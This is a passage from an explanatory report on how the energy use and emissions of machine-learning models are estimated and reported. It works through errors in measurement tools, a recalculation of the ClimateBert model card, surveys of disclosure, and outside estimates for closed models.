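Energy Usage evidently missed the GPU, since its figure implies an average power draw of less than half a watt. The other four tools' energy estimates differ by a factor of two, and their emissions estimates by a factor of 4.5. The tool with the highest energy estimate has the lowest emissions estimate. Three of the tools multiply by a default PUE of 1.58 or 1.67, which explains part of the difference in energy. The emissions estimates differ more because the tools used different carbon intensities for France, where the carbon intensity was about 30 to 40 g/kWh at the time.

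The last column also lists 350 grams for Green Algorithms, but Bannour and colleagues write that the tool used 39 g/kWh, which would give 54 grams for this run. Kilowatt-hours, with any PUE divided out, are therefore a better basis for comparing tools.

### An architecture search that was 88 times too high

Errors in measuring power are small compared with the error from a wrong assumption about what ran. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated that the neural architecture search Google ran to find the Evolved Transformer, a language model design, emitted 284 tons of CO2eq. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), the Evolved Transformer matched the quality of the original Transformer and was about 1.3 times faster.

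Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the figure from the actual search and got 3.2 tons, 88 times less. The causes multiply:

| Cause | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| The search used a smaller model than Strubell and colleagues assumed | 2.3 |
| It used smaller batches | 8 |
| It ran on different chips in a more efficient data centre | 5 |

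A search must train many candidates, so Google tested them on a small stand-in for the full model. Strubell and colleagues, who had no access to Google's records, based their estimate on the full model, Nvidia's P100 GPUs and an average American data centre with a PUE of 1.58. Google used its own TPU v2 chips in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10. The difference in PUE accounts for a factor of 1.4, and the difference in chips accounts for most of the rest.

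The electricity's carbon intensity made almost no difference, because at 431 g/kWh it was practically the same as the US average of 429. Both this intensity and the figure of 3.2 tons are "net", meaning that they deduct clean energy Google bought on the same grid in the same hour.

Most of the paper's authors worked at Google, which had an interest in a low figure. Readers can at least check the multiplication. *Primer* (2021), which reuses the estimate for a later search, gives the computing time as 1,360 TPU days. Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 221 watts per chip, including its share of the server:

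1,360 × 24 h × 0.221 kW × 1.10 × 0.431 kg/kWh = 3,420 kg

That is within 7% of 3.2 tons. The same check would not have exposed the error in the 2019 estimate, because the error was not in the multiplication. Only someone who knew what the search had run could correct it. A model card written at the time would have recorded that information and prevented the mistake, even if the card's wattage figure had been 40% off.

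In 2025, after the old figure had been corrected, Zschache and Hartwig still repeated the well-known comparison based on it, that training one large model can emit as much as five cars do in their lifetimes. They added, however, that the measurements include thousands of tuning jobs.

### The main sources of error

The percentages below are relative to the true value, so −50% means that the reported figure is half of what it should be.

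| Source of error | Direction | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about what ran | Either | 88 times too high in the architecture search |
| Development runs left out of the project total | Too low | −20% for Noor, about −96% for Moshi |
| Full TDP for a lightly loaded GPU | Too high | 2 to 5 times |
| Wrong rating for the chip | Either | −33% for 300 W instead of 450 W |
| GPU power sensor | Either | 5% |
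| CodeCarbon's load formula for CPUs | Either | −60% to +190% |
| Fans, power supply and other parts left out | Too low | −20% to −30% on a one-GPU workstation |
| Idle GPUs left out of a CPU job | Too low | −75% or more on an eight-GPU server, together with the other missing parts |
| Whole machine counted for a job that shares it | Too high | 4 times for a job with a quarter of the machine |
| PUE left out | Too low | −9% at a PUE of 1.1, −34% at 1.52 |
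| National instead of regional carbon intensity | Either | −61% to 15 times too high in the United States |
| Annual average for a one-hour job | Either | 11 to 45% on average, depending on the country |

Some rows overlap, so an author shouldn't apply all of them to the same figure.

### When errors cancel

As in the BLOOM accounting, the excess in a full-TDP estimate can make up for leaving out the host (the rest of the server) and the building, sometimes almost exactly. Suppose a GPU with a TDP of 300 watts draws 60% of that on average, the host adds 30% to the GPU's power, and the PUE is 1.3:

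300 × 0.6 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 304 W

An author who simply enters 300 watts is within 2% of the power drawn by the whole site. The next job on the same machine may be quite different. If the host draws the same 54 watts whatever the GPU is doing, the results are:

| GPU power | GPU and host | Whole site | Error of the 300 W estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 W (30% of TDP) | 144 W | 187 W | +60% |
| 180 W (60% of TDP) | 234 W | 304 W | −1% |
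| 270 W (90% of TDP) | 324 W | 421 W | −29% |

Patterson and colleagues measured P100 GPUs with a thermal design power (TDP) of 300 watts. The GPUs averaged 271 watts each, including the host CPU, memory, fans and network, so TDP was only 11% too high as an estimate for the servers. For the whole site, including overhead such as cooling, it would have been 30% too low at the average American power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.59.

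Correcting only one of these errors can make the estimate less accurate. If the author in the example replaces the TDP with a sensor reading of 180 watts and changes nothing else, the estimate for the site goes from 1% too low to 41% too low. The reading is still useful because it is accurate for the GPU.

### From one figure to a range

Averaging over repeated runs reduces random error but not bias, which shifts every run in the same direction. In *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026) found that repeated CodeCarbon readings had a standard deviation of at most 1.5%. For the total of 100 similar runs, that random error shrinks to at most 0.15%. But if CodeCarbon's readings are 25% too low on that machine, the total will be 25% too low as well.

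Stable readings can therefore be mistaken for accurate ones. *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists CodeCarbon among the tools that "deliver precise measurements". In Fischer's test, its readings were repeatable, but its total was inaccurate.

To get a range, the author first corrects any bias whose direction and approximate size are known, then uses the remaining uncertainty to set a low, a central and a high value for each factor. Suppose CodeCarbon 3 reports 10 kWh for a project on an office workstation with one GPU. The author has no meter and assumes the same bias of 20 to 30% that Fischer found on a similar machine. Up to 10% of the computing may be missing from the logs. The carbon intensity is 350 g/kWh, which the author believes is right to within 10%.

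| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, corrected for bias | 10 ÷ 0.80 = 12.5 kWh | 10 ÷ 0.75 = 13.3 kWh | 10 ÷ 0.70 = 14.3 kWh |
| Allowance for missing runs | × 1.00 | × 1.05 | × 1.10 |
| Carbon intensity | 315 g/kWh | 350 g/kWh | 385 g/kWh |
| Emissions | 3.9 kg | 4.9 kg | 6.1 kg |

Without the correction, the result would be 3.5 kg, below the low figure. Writing "3.5 kg ± 10%" would give a range of about 3.2 to 3.9 kg and miss nearly all the plausible values. The uncorrected 3.5 kg can go in the emissions field, with the corrected central value and its range in the comments, as with a whole-site figure.

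The range in the table assumes that every factor is at its lowest or highest value at once. If the errors are small and have nothing to do with each other, that is unlikely, and the author can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Here the doubts are about 7% for the energy, 5% for the missing runs and 10% for the carbon intensity:

√(7² + 5² + 10²) ≈ 13%

This gives 4.3 to 5.5 kg. The wider range is safer for a card because it is easier to check and doesn't depend on the errors being independent. The comments should name the method used. If a factor could be wrong by a multiple, such as two, the author should divide and multiply the central value by that multiple, because subtracting and adding 100% would give a low figure of zero.

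A short test with a meter is better than a borrowed correction factor. In 2023 tests, Bouza Heguerte and colleagues found that energy use hardly changed from one epoch to the next, so measuring a few epochs is enough. If the meter shows 0.53 kWh and CodeCarbon shows 0.40, the author can multiply the project's CodeCarbon readings by 1.33, as long as the other runs load the machine in a similar way. Running the tracking software raised energy use by less than 2% for most trackers in the same tests, and by 3.5% for Eco2AI.

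Sometimes an author knows which way an estimate is off but not by how much, for example when the only measurement is a GPU reading from a rented server. A lower bound such as "at least 19.2 kWh" is then better than an invented range, as it is when runs are missing.

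## A completed card, recalculated and checked

Hershcovich and colleagues filled in their card for ClimateBert, a language model for texts about climate change, and published the calculations behind it. The multiplications are correct, but the inputs are harder to confirm. Two of them, the power and the carbon intensity, could each change the result by more than 10%.

### Reproducing the results

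The card lists 0.7 kW and 470 g/kWh, so every hour of computing causes 329 grams of emissions. For the inference figure, the team ran 100,000 samples through the model in 0.187 hours, or about 11 minutes, with a batch size of 512.

| Result | Calculation | On the card |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | 8 × 0.7 × 470 = 2,632 g | 2.63 kg |
| All experiments | 288 × 0.7 × 470 = 94,752 g | 94.75 kg |
| One inference | 0.187 × 0.7 × 470 ÷ 100,000 = 0.000615 g | 0.62 mg |

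The energy, which the card leaves out, is 5.6 kWh for the final model and 201.6 kWh for all experiments.

### The power figure

Hershcovich and colleagues write that the server had two Nvidia RTX A5000 GPUs drawing 230 watts each, and that they added 120 watts for the remaining hardware. That makes 580 watts, but the card has 700. They may have added the 120 watts once per GPU, since 2 × (230 + 120) is 700, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

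The model's own paper, Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *ClimateBert*, describes the 0.7 kW as the "power consumption of GPU server". So the figure is meant to cover the whole server, but it is still unclear whether anyone measured it. The choice of power changes the total considerably:

| What the power covers | Power | Energy, all experiments | Emissions at 470 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
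| Two GPUs | 0.46 kW | 132.5 kWh | 62.3 kg |
| Two GPUs and 120 W for the rest | 0.58 kW | 167.0 kWh | 78.5 kg |
| Figure on the card | 0.70 kW | 201.6 kWh | 94.75 kg |

The printed total is 21% higher than the total calculated from the listed parts and 52% higher than the figure for the GPUs alone, which the card's rules would have allowed. Actual emissions could be lower than even 62.3 kg, since the GPUs may have drawn less than 230 watts on average.

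### The hours

The 288 hours, or 12 full days, are an estimate. In the paper's appendix, Hershcovich and colleagues say the true time was probably shorter, but they don't give a margin, although their own instructions call for one. The comments field on the model's Hugging Face page mentions only a way to make the model smaller, so someone who reads the card there won't learn that the hours are probably too high.

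The rest of the project gives some idea of whether 288 hours is plausible. The team trained four final variants of ClimateBert, one on all the text and three on 70% of it. If training time is proportional to the amount of text and the full variant took 8 hours, all four took about 25 hours. That leaves 263 hours, enough for more than 30 full runs. But Webersinke and colleagues report trying only a few combinations of settings. They also trained the models on three small tasks, 60 times each, and describe those runs as short. Either the 288-hour figure is much too high or the 8-hour figure is too low.

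### The carbon intensity

The 470 g/kWh figure comes from the German environment agency, and Webersinke and colleagues specify that it is for 2018. It is probably rounded from the 468 g/kWh in Icha (2020), *Entwicklung der spezifischen Kohlendioxid-Emissionen des deutschen Strommix in den Jahren 1990-2019*. The agency also published the 468 g/kWh value in English, in *CO2 emissions per kilowatt hour of electricity in further decline in 2019*.

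The 468 grams include only CO2, while the card asks for CO2eq. The figure is also for too early a year. The first version of the ClimateBert paper appeared in October 2021, so the experiments probably ran that year, and Icha's table already had an estimate of 401 g/kWh for 2019.

The agency has since revised its data. The table below uses values from *Entwicklung der spezifischen Treibhausgas-Emissionen des deutschen Strommix in den Jahren 1990-2025* (Icha and Lauf, 2026). The values with upstream emissions are life-cycle factors. The last column multiplies the card's 201.6 kWh by the middle value, direct CO2eq.

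| Year | CO2 only | CO2eq | CO2eq with upstream | ClimateBert total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 473 g/kWh | 481 g/kWh | 545 g/kWh | 97.0 kg |
| 2021 | 406 g/kWh | 414 g/kWh | 477 g/kWh | 83.5 kg |
| 2022 | 433 g/kWh | 441 g/kWh | 503 g/kWh | 88.9 kg |
| 2025 (estimate) | 344 g/kWh | 352 g/kWh | 406 g/kWh | 71.0 kg |

For 2021, the card's 470 g/kWh is 14% too high as a direct factor but only 1.5% too low as a life-cycle factor. If the card is meant to include upstream emissions, the errors from using an old year and leaving out some gases happen to nearly cancel. The 350 g/kWh in the earlier German examples is close to the direct value for 2025, so it suits a recent run but not this one.

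The agency's table has another column that is easy to pick by mistake. Its factor for 2018 is 517 g/kWh instead of 473, because it divides all the CO2 from German power stations by the electricity used within Germany. Germany exported more electricity than it imported that year, so this factor assigns the emissions of the exported electricity to German users. The 473 is the better choice for a card because it divides the emissions by all the electricity those power stations supplied to consumers.

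### The later ClimateBert cards

In September 2022 the team trained its recommended variant further on a larger collection of text. The current page, ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-f*, lists 48 hours for the final model and 350 for all experiments. The power and carbon intensity are unchanged, and the results are again correct:

48 × 0.7 × 470 = 15,792 g, or 15.79 kg

350 × 0.7 × 470 = 115,150 g, or 115.15 kg

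The 48 hours reported for the final model is six times the earlier figure of 8, but the text grew only from about 1.66 million paragraphs to "more than 2 million", which alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The new figure fits the project better. If the full variant took 48 hours, all four variants would have taken about 149, leaving around 200 for everything else. The increase may therefore be partly a correction. If so, the 2.63 kg in the 2022 paper was several times too low, but neither the paper nor the page explains the change.

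ClimateBERT's cards for two other variants, *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-d* and *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-s*, list the same 48 hours, 350 hours, 15.79 kg and 115.15 kg. Adding up the three totals would give 345 kg.

That sum almost certainly counts the same experiments three times. Webersinke and colleagues call the 350 hours the "combined training time of all experiments", and their paper covers all four variants. The Hugging Face pages don't mention that the total is shared.

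It is less clear whether the three final-model figures can be added. Each variant had its own final run, so adding them would be right if each run took 48 hours. But two variants used only 70% of the text, so their runs should have taken about 34 hours, and the team says it updates only the recommended variant. The 48 hours on the other two cards may have been copied from the recommended variant's card.

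It is also unclear whether the 350 hours include the earlier 288. If they don't, the project took 638 hours and caused about 210 kg of carbon emissions, assuming the power and carbon intensity reported in the card.

The recommended variant's page lists all eleven fields in a table in the text, but the header that Hugging Face's software reads contains only the language, the licence and a tag. An automated search for models that report emissions would probably miss this one.

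### The environmental-claims card

The same group later built a model that detects environmental claims in company texts. It started from ClimateBert and needed only a little extra training. Its original page, ClimateBERT's *Model Card for environmental-claims*, differs from the ClimateBert card in nearly every field:

| Item | ClimateBert, later card | Environmental-claims model |
|---|---|---|
| Time, final model | 48 hours | Under 5 minutes |
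| Time, all experiments | 350 hours | 60 hours |
| Power | 0.7 kW | 0.3 kW |
| Energy, all experiments (calculated) | 245 kWh | 18 kWh |
| Location | Germany | Switzerland |
| Energy mix | 470 g/kWh | 89 g/kWh |
| Emissions, final model | 15.79 kg | 2.2 g |
| Emissions, all experiments | 115.15 kg | 1.6 kg |
| Emissions, one inference | 0.62 mg | 0.0067 mg |

The training figures are again correct. Five minutes at 0.3 kW and 89 g/kWh produce 2.2 grams of emissions, and 60 hours produce 1,602 grams. Since the final run took less than five minutes, 2.2 grams is an upper limit. The whole project took at least 720 times as long as the final run, so a card that reported only the final run would have left out more than 99.8% of the project's emissions.

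ClimateBert's total emissions are 72 times as high, but its energy use is only about 14 times as high. The rest of the difference comes from the Swiss grid.

The inference figures differ by a factor of about 92. The carbon intensity accounts for a factor of 5.3 and the power for 2.3. The remaining factor of 7.5 must come from the time per sample, which is 6.7 milliseconds for ClimateBert and 0.9 for the newer model. The gap is surprising for two models with the same basic design. Shorter texts or a different batch size could explain it, but neither card gives the length of a sample, and the newer one doesn't give the batch size either. The inference figures therefore don't reliably show which model is more efficient.

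The Swiss card gives no source or year for its 89 g/kWh. According to strom.ch's *CO2-Gehalt des Strommix Schweiz bis 2050* (2026), the carbon intensity of electricity consumed in Switzerland was over 180 g/kWh in the mid-2010s, 57 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and most of these emissions came from imports. The card's figure is plausible, but the project's total would be 1.0 kg at 57 g/kWh or 3.2 kg at 180 g/kWh, instead of 1.6 kg.

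The card names ClimateBert as the starting point. This matters because the final run used at most 0.025 kWh, while ClimateBert's own card implies that training ClimateBert used 33.6 kWh.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can do the following checks in a few minutes. The last column shows the results for the ClimateBert card in the 2022 paper.

| Check | What to do | Result for ClimateBert |
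|---|---|---|
| Units | Repeat the multiplication with kilowatts, hours and grams | Correct. The power is in kilowatts although the field asks for watts |
| Device count | Find out how many devices ran, and whether the hours are clock hours or device-hours | Two GPUs, named only in the paper. "12 days" suggests clock hours |
| Implied average power | Divide the energy by the device-hours and compare the result with the chip's rating | 350 W per GPU, against 230 W. The figure must include other hardware |
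| Implied carbon intensity | Divide the emissions by the energy and compare the result with a published value for the same place and year | 470 g/kWh, against 414 for direct CO2eq in 2021 |
| Scope | List which hardware, runs and overheads the figure covers | Whole server and all experiments. No sign of a PUE. The original DistilRoBERTa model's training is not included |
| Repeated totals | Look for the same total on the cards of related models | Three of the later cards share 115.15 kg |

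The results of the two divisions need to be compared with an outside source, because if the author calculated the emissions by multiplying the card's own entries, dividing will only return those entries. ClimateBert's figures agree with each other, and a discrepancy that needs explaining appears only when they are compared with the GPU's rating and the environment agency's table.

A reviewer who finds a mismatch should ask about it before assuming a mistake. For example, if the 700 watts had come from a meter, it would be a better figure than the 580 watts from the list of parts.

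### The ClimateBert card with a range

The version below uses only published information about the 2022 card. The central value assumes 580 watts, the low value 460 watts, and the high value 700 watts. All three use the original hours and the direct carbon intensity for 2021.

| Item | Printed card | Rewritten card |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available | Yes | Yes, with a link to the weights |
| Time, final model | 8 hours | 8 hours on two GPUs, for one of four variants. A later card lists 48 hours |
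| Time, all experiments | 288 hours | Up to 288 hours, for all four variants together |
| Power | 0.7 kW | 580 W: two RTX A5000 GPUs at 230 W each and 120 W for other hardware |
| Location | Germany | Germany |
| Energy mix | 470 g/kWh | 414 g/kWh, direct CO2eq for 2021, from Icha and Lauf |
| Emissions, final model | 2.63 kg | 1.9 kg (1.5 to 2.3) |
| Emissions, all experiments | 94.75 kg | 69 kg (55 to 83) |
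| Emissions, one inference | 0.62 mg | 0.45 mg (0.36 to 0.54), at a batch size of 512 |
| Positive impact | Building block | Building block, for example for tools that detect greenwashing |
| Comments | None in the printed table | The total is probably too high because the hours are a cautious estimate. It covers all four variants, so readers should not add it to the totals on their cards |
| Energy, all experiments | – | 167 kWh (132 to 202) |
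| Not included | – | Cooling and other building overhead, manufacture of the hardware, training of DistilRoBERTa |

The range for all experiments covers only the uncertainty about the power, because Hershcovich and colleagues give no lower limit for the hours. If the work took 200 hours, the central value would fall from 69 to 48 kg.

The printed 94.75 kg is above the range. Including upstream emissions would raise the carbon intensity to 477 g/kWh and the range to 63–96 kg, which just includes the printed figure. A reader can't tell which range to use unless the card specifies whether its carbon intensity is a direct or a life-cycle factor.

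## Whether a rough figure is better than none

The total on the ClimateBert card, 94.75 kg, is 37% above the central value in the rewritten card. The error is large, but readers can find and correct it because the card also lists the hours, the power and the carbon intensity. If the team had waited for a meter before publishing anything, readers would have had no estimate to check.

### What readers can do with rough inputs

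In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models, estimated the energy use for its model at 570,000 to 760,000 kWh and the emissions at 2 to 300 tons of CO2eq (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The emissions estimate looks almost useless because the highest figure is 150 times the lowest.

The two energy figures differ by only a third, though, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the carbon intensity. A reader who learns where the machines were located can remove most of that uncertainty. At 350 g/kWh, for example, the emissions would be 200 to 266 tons. The reader can also see that the 2-ton figure needs an explanation, because it implies about 3 g/kWh, far below the life-cycle figure of 24 g/kWh for hydroelectricity. The low estimate probably counts only direct emissions from generation or deducts renewable energy certificates.

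Nobody could have worked this out from "2 to 300 tons" alone. The case for reporting rough figures is therefore much stronger for the inputs than for the total. A total with an unknown method and scope may be worse than an empty field, because readers can't correct it and may still repeat it.

Hershcovich and colleagues concede that their card requires less precise details than existing tools do, and that this could make it less useful for decisions. They reply that authors might otherwise report nothing, and that stating the uncertainty may keep readers from relying on the figure too much. The first reason depends on people being willing to fill in a form if it is simple enough.

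### How much developers disclose

The evidence for that assumption is weak. The survey of 100 EMNLP papers covers 2021, before the card existed, and Hershcovich and colleagues counted borderline cases as reported. Many papers gave a computing time only for specific steps, and only so that others could reproduce the results. An automatic search of NLP papers from 2016 to 2022 found a growing but still very small number of authors mentioning energy and emissions.

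Hugging Face's emissions field is a better test, since a single number is simpler than eleven fields. Yet Castaño and colleagues found that the share of models with a figure had stalled by 2023. AutoTrain had filled in most of the entries, and many of those models had no other documentation. About 50 manual entries remained after the researchers removed undocumented models, suspicious figures and repeated versions of the same model. Simplicity seems to help much less than software that fills in the field automatically.

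A site with millions of models includes many quick experiments, so its average is a poor guide to the models that people use. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) looked at 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. They counted disclosure as direct if the developer gave energy or emissions, and as indirect if the developer gave enough information about the computing or the weights for others to estimate them. They count an estimate from TDP as direct disclosure, so their standard is no stricter than the card's.

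No developer directly disclosed energy use or emissions before 2019. The share of notable models released with some figure peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell as more of the leading models became commercial products. In the first quarter of 2025, most notable models came with neither direct nor indirect disclosure.

Luccioni and colleagues also weighted disclosure by how much each model was used, with data from OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many language models. Of its 20 most used models in May 2025, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a direct figure.

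| Survey | What it covers | Share with energy or emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hershcovich and colleagues | 100 papers from EMNLP 2021 | 0% |
| Castaño and colleagues | 170,464 models on Hugging Face, March 2023 | 0.8% |
| Luccioni and colleagues | Notable models released in 2022, the best year | 10% |
| Luccioni and colleagues | Use of the leading models on OpenRouter, May 2025, by tokens | 2% |

Another 14% of the use on OpenRouter went through models with indirect disclosure, and 84% through models with none.

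The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 questions, seems to show a further decline in transparency. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, was still among the three most open companies in 2025 but no longer disclosed its energy use or emissions.

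The index's three points for energy, carbon and water cover only the final training run. A company in the position of Moshi's developer could therefore earn all three while leaving out more than 96% of its computing.

These surveys suggest two separate problems. A small research team may not know how to get a figure, and a simple card helps with that. A large AI company has the engineers, meters and electricity bills to produce one, so if it publishes nothing, the reasons are more likely commercial. In that case, a rule or pressure from customers would probably do more than a better template.

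### Numbers that look more exact than they are

An emissions figure with two decimals looks like a measurement. The 94.75 kg on the ClimateBert card implies that the team knew the total to within about 10 grams, although its appendix says that the hours used in the calculation were probably too high. Hershcovich and colleagues answer this objection by asking authors to state their confidence, but the multiplication produces the decimals automatically, and authors can complete the card without stating a margin. Rounding to one or two significant digits would be a simple improvement.

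Rounding a figure doesn't help if the method behind it is in doubt. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy used by one engineer's sessions with the coding assistant Claude Code over ten weeks, from logs containing nearly a billion tokens. EcoLogits, a tool that calculates energy from the tokens a model generates, gave about 10 kWh, while the researchers' own estimator gave about 250 kWh.

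The two estimates differ mainly in how they count text that the model has already processed. A coding assistant repeatedly refers back to the earlier conversation, so the server caches the processed text to avoid reprocessing it. This cached text made up 94.8% of the tokens. EcoLogits leaves it out, while the other estimator includes the energy used to read it from memory. Without that energy, the second estimate falls from about 250 to 36.8 kWh, which is still 3.7 times the first.

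Nobody has checked either method against a meter for requests this long. Tests of the model behind the higher estimate used requests with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, and the engineer's requests were typically hundreds of times longer. At the US average of 384 g/kWh, the electricity would have caused 4 kg of emissions by the lower estimate or 96 kg by the higher one. Reporting either figure to more decimal places would not make it more believable.

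I think this is a better argument for publishing rough figures from the provider than for publishing none. Anthropic, which runs the model, could estimate its energy use by multiplying device-hours by TDP. Fischer's static estimates were wrong by up to 40% in tests on a single workstation. The error may well be different in a data centre, but one of that size would be small next to a factor of 25.

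### Comparisons that the figures can't support

Hershcovich and colleagues tell reviewers not to judge research by its emissions. They add, though, that attention to efficiency might reduce inequality, because more people can do research that needs less computing.

The instruction is hard to follow because the card includes emissions per inference so that readers can compare models. An author who counts carefully will report higher emissions than one who doesn't. In the earlier example of the ten-hour run, the total was 6.7 kg if the author counted only the GPUs and 12.6 kg for the whole site. A reader who saw only these two totals on different cards would prefer the less complete one.

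Differences between the emissions totals that teams report currently reflect mostly what each team chose to count. A common scope for model cards would solve this, as would separate lines for the processors and the whole site.

### Figures that lose their caveats

Strubell and colleagues estimated emissions of 284 tons for the Evolved Transformer search, which the press turned into the lifetime emissions of five cars. According to Luccioni and colleagues, the figure began to spread through a social media post that included a table from the paper. News outlets picked it up, and people came to treat it as the footprint of training any AI model. Strubell and colleagues' paper also gives as little as 11.8 kg for training a single model, about 24,000 times less than for the search.

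The "five cars" figure is far too high for most research projects, and it now greatly understates the emissions of the largest models. Google reports 1,248 tons for its Gemma models and Meta reports 11,390 tons for Llama 3, about 4 and 40 times that figure.

The claim that a ChatGPT request takes 3 watt-hours has even weaker support. In 2023 the chairman of Google's parent company said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Someone then took Google's 2009 figure for a search, 0.3 watt-hours, and multiplied it by ten. The chairman's remark was about cost, was not based on a measurement, and came from a competitor of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT.

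Luccioni and colleagues read 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that they found in April 2025. Of these, 53 gave the 3 watt-hour figure or the comparison with a web search, and another 22 gave other exact figures. These 75 articles didn't mention any uncertainty or didn't even name a source. Only five articles called for caution or more transparency.

Hershcovich and colleagues reply that authors should state their confidence, but this doesn't fully meet the objection. A caveat in the comments field is lost when someone copies only the number, and even careful researchers drop caveats. For example, Luccioni and colleagues give 3,500 MWh as the energy required to pre-train Llama 4 Scout. Meta's card contains no such measurement. The figure exactly equals the model's GPU-hours multiplied by full TDP, so it is presumably a static estimate, but they present it without that caveat.

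People are less likely to leave out the range by accident if it is in the same field as the number, as in "69 kg (55 to 83)", than if it is in a note further down.

However, outsiders produced both of the famous figures because they had no first-hand data. Keeping rough figures out of model cards would not have prevented either one, but a rough figure in a card from Google would have prevented the first.

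### Greenwashing

Greenwashing means making something look better for the environment than it is, often by drawing attention to one favourable detail. Hershcovich and colleagues admit that their card could be used this way if reporting became mandatory, rewards depended on the result and nobody checked whether authors were honest. They suggest that remedies used for companies, such as ClimateBert, could work here too.

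ClimateBert analyses text, so a tool built on it might flag a vague promise in a company report, but it can't check whether a GPU drew 200 or 300 watts, or whether a team left out its failed runs.

The divisions in the reviewer's checklist don't catch deliberately false figures either, if the figures are consistent with each other. Suppose the ClimateBert card had listed 8 hours in both time fields. The total for all experiments would have been 2.63 kg instead of 94.75 kg, but every calculation on the card would still have been correct, and only someone with the scheduler's log could have noticed the false entry.

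Authors have little reason to lie on a voluntary card that carries no reward. They would have a reason if a conference gave prizes for low emissions or a funder set a limit, and the conference or funder would then need access to logs or meter readings to check the figures. Without that access, it would be safer to reward complete reporting than low numbers.

The card might also fail to change anything. Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that awareness is only a first step and isn't enough to change behaviour. This objection applies equally to an exact figure, so it is no reason to report nothing rather than an estimate.

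### Estimating closed models from outside

For the most widely used models, the choice is currently between an outsider's estimate and no figure. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. On 29 September 2026, Sustainable AI Group released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method intended to fill this gap. A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private, such as Claude or GPT.

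The method has four steps:

1. **Testing.** The group ran more than 20 open models, with between 20 billion and 2.8 trillion weights, on known hardware. It made over 2,400 test runs with different batch sizes and server set-ups and measured the energy.
2. **Mapping.** It matched each closed model to the open models that perform most like it. According to Saporiti (2026), in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*, the match relies on speed, which the group takes from figures that the developers publish.
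3. **Projection.** It placed the closed model on the power curves measured for those open models.
4. **Distribution.** It expressed the result as a range, since several set-ups could explain the same performance.

An invented example shows why the estimate has to be a range. Suppose a closed model produces 80 tokens per second. In the tests, a small open model reached that speed with large batches, using 0.3 joules per token, and a large one reached it with small batches and more GPUs, using 1.2 joules per token. Either setup could explain the closed model's speed, so the estimate has to range from 0.3 to 1.2 joules per token, a factor of four.

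The group estimates the energy use of Google's Gemini models differently because they run on the company's own TPU chips, whose energy use outsiders can't measure directly. It starts from Google's published energy figure and adjusts it using each model's observed performance, the chips' published power ratings and assumptions about how Google deploys them. It also calibrates its other estimates against the few figures that providers have released, so any peculiarity in those figures carries over to the estimates.

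The group found that choosing a different model for the same task could change energy use by a factor of more than 30. On average, the most capable versions used nearly four times as much energy as the lightweight ones. A typical agentic session, in which the model works through a task with tools, used 27 times as much as a typical chat. Price is a poor substitute for an energy figure, because the cheaper of two models had the higher estimated energy use in about a fifth of the comparisons.

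These results are more trustworthy when the difference is large. A factor of 30 would still show a real difference even if the estimates had considerable error. A factor of four is no larger than the range in the invented example, though an average over many models is more reliable than a single comparison. When two models' ranges overlap heavily, their central values are weak evidence of which model has the higher energy use or emissions.

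The emissions figure also depends on the assumed carbon intensity and PUE. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* defaults to 640 g/kWh, for gas generators at the data centre, and a PUE of 1.45. If the servers use 10 watt-hours for a session, the electricity causes 9.3 grams of emissions under these defaults, but 4.2 grams at 350 g/kWh and a PUE of 1.2. The dashboard also adds emissions from making the hardware and building the data centre, which the card leaves out, so an author shouldn't copy its total into the inference field.

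Luccioni and Gamazaychikov, who criticised the lack of disclosure in 2025, founded the group, which advises companies on measuring AI emissions. It has published its data and intends to replace its estimates wherever a provider publishes trustworthy measurements. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News that he hopes providers who think the estimates are wrong will prove it with data. If they do, the estimates will have led to disclosure, which is perhaps the most useful thing a rough figure can do.

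### How accurate a figure has to be

The question of whether a rough figure is good enough has no single answer, because people use the figures for different purposes.

| Use | Accuracy that suffices |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Within a factor of two or three |
| An institution's inventory | Depends on computing's share of the total, with known bias corrected |
| Comparing models | Errors clearly smaller than the difference, and the same method for both |
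| Legal compliance | Whatever the rule specifies, with a documented method |

A large error in an energy estimate does little harm to a team that wants to understand its own work. ClimateBert's card shows 36 times as many hours for all experiments as for the final model. If the true power were half the stated value, both energy totals would halve and their ratio would stay the same. The team would still learn that cutting back its experiments saves far more energy than speeding up the final run.

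An institution adds many figures together, so it needs to know whether they tend to be all too high or all too low. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled a university with 20,000 students that buys access to language models. Multiplying a provider's typical energy per query by the number of prompts underestimated the university's energy use by a factor of about 3.4.

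One reason is that a few requests use most of the energy. Suppose nine requests use 0.3 watt-hours each and a tenth uses 4. The median is 0.3 watt-hours, but the average is 0.67, and the tenth request accounts for 60% of the total. In Garland and Heneghan's model, the top tenth of requests also accounts for roughly 60% of the energy. The other reason is that one visible prompt can trigger several hidden calls to the model.

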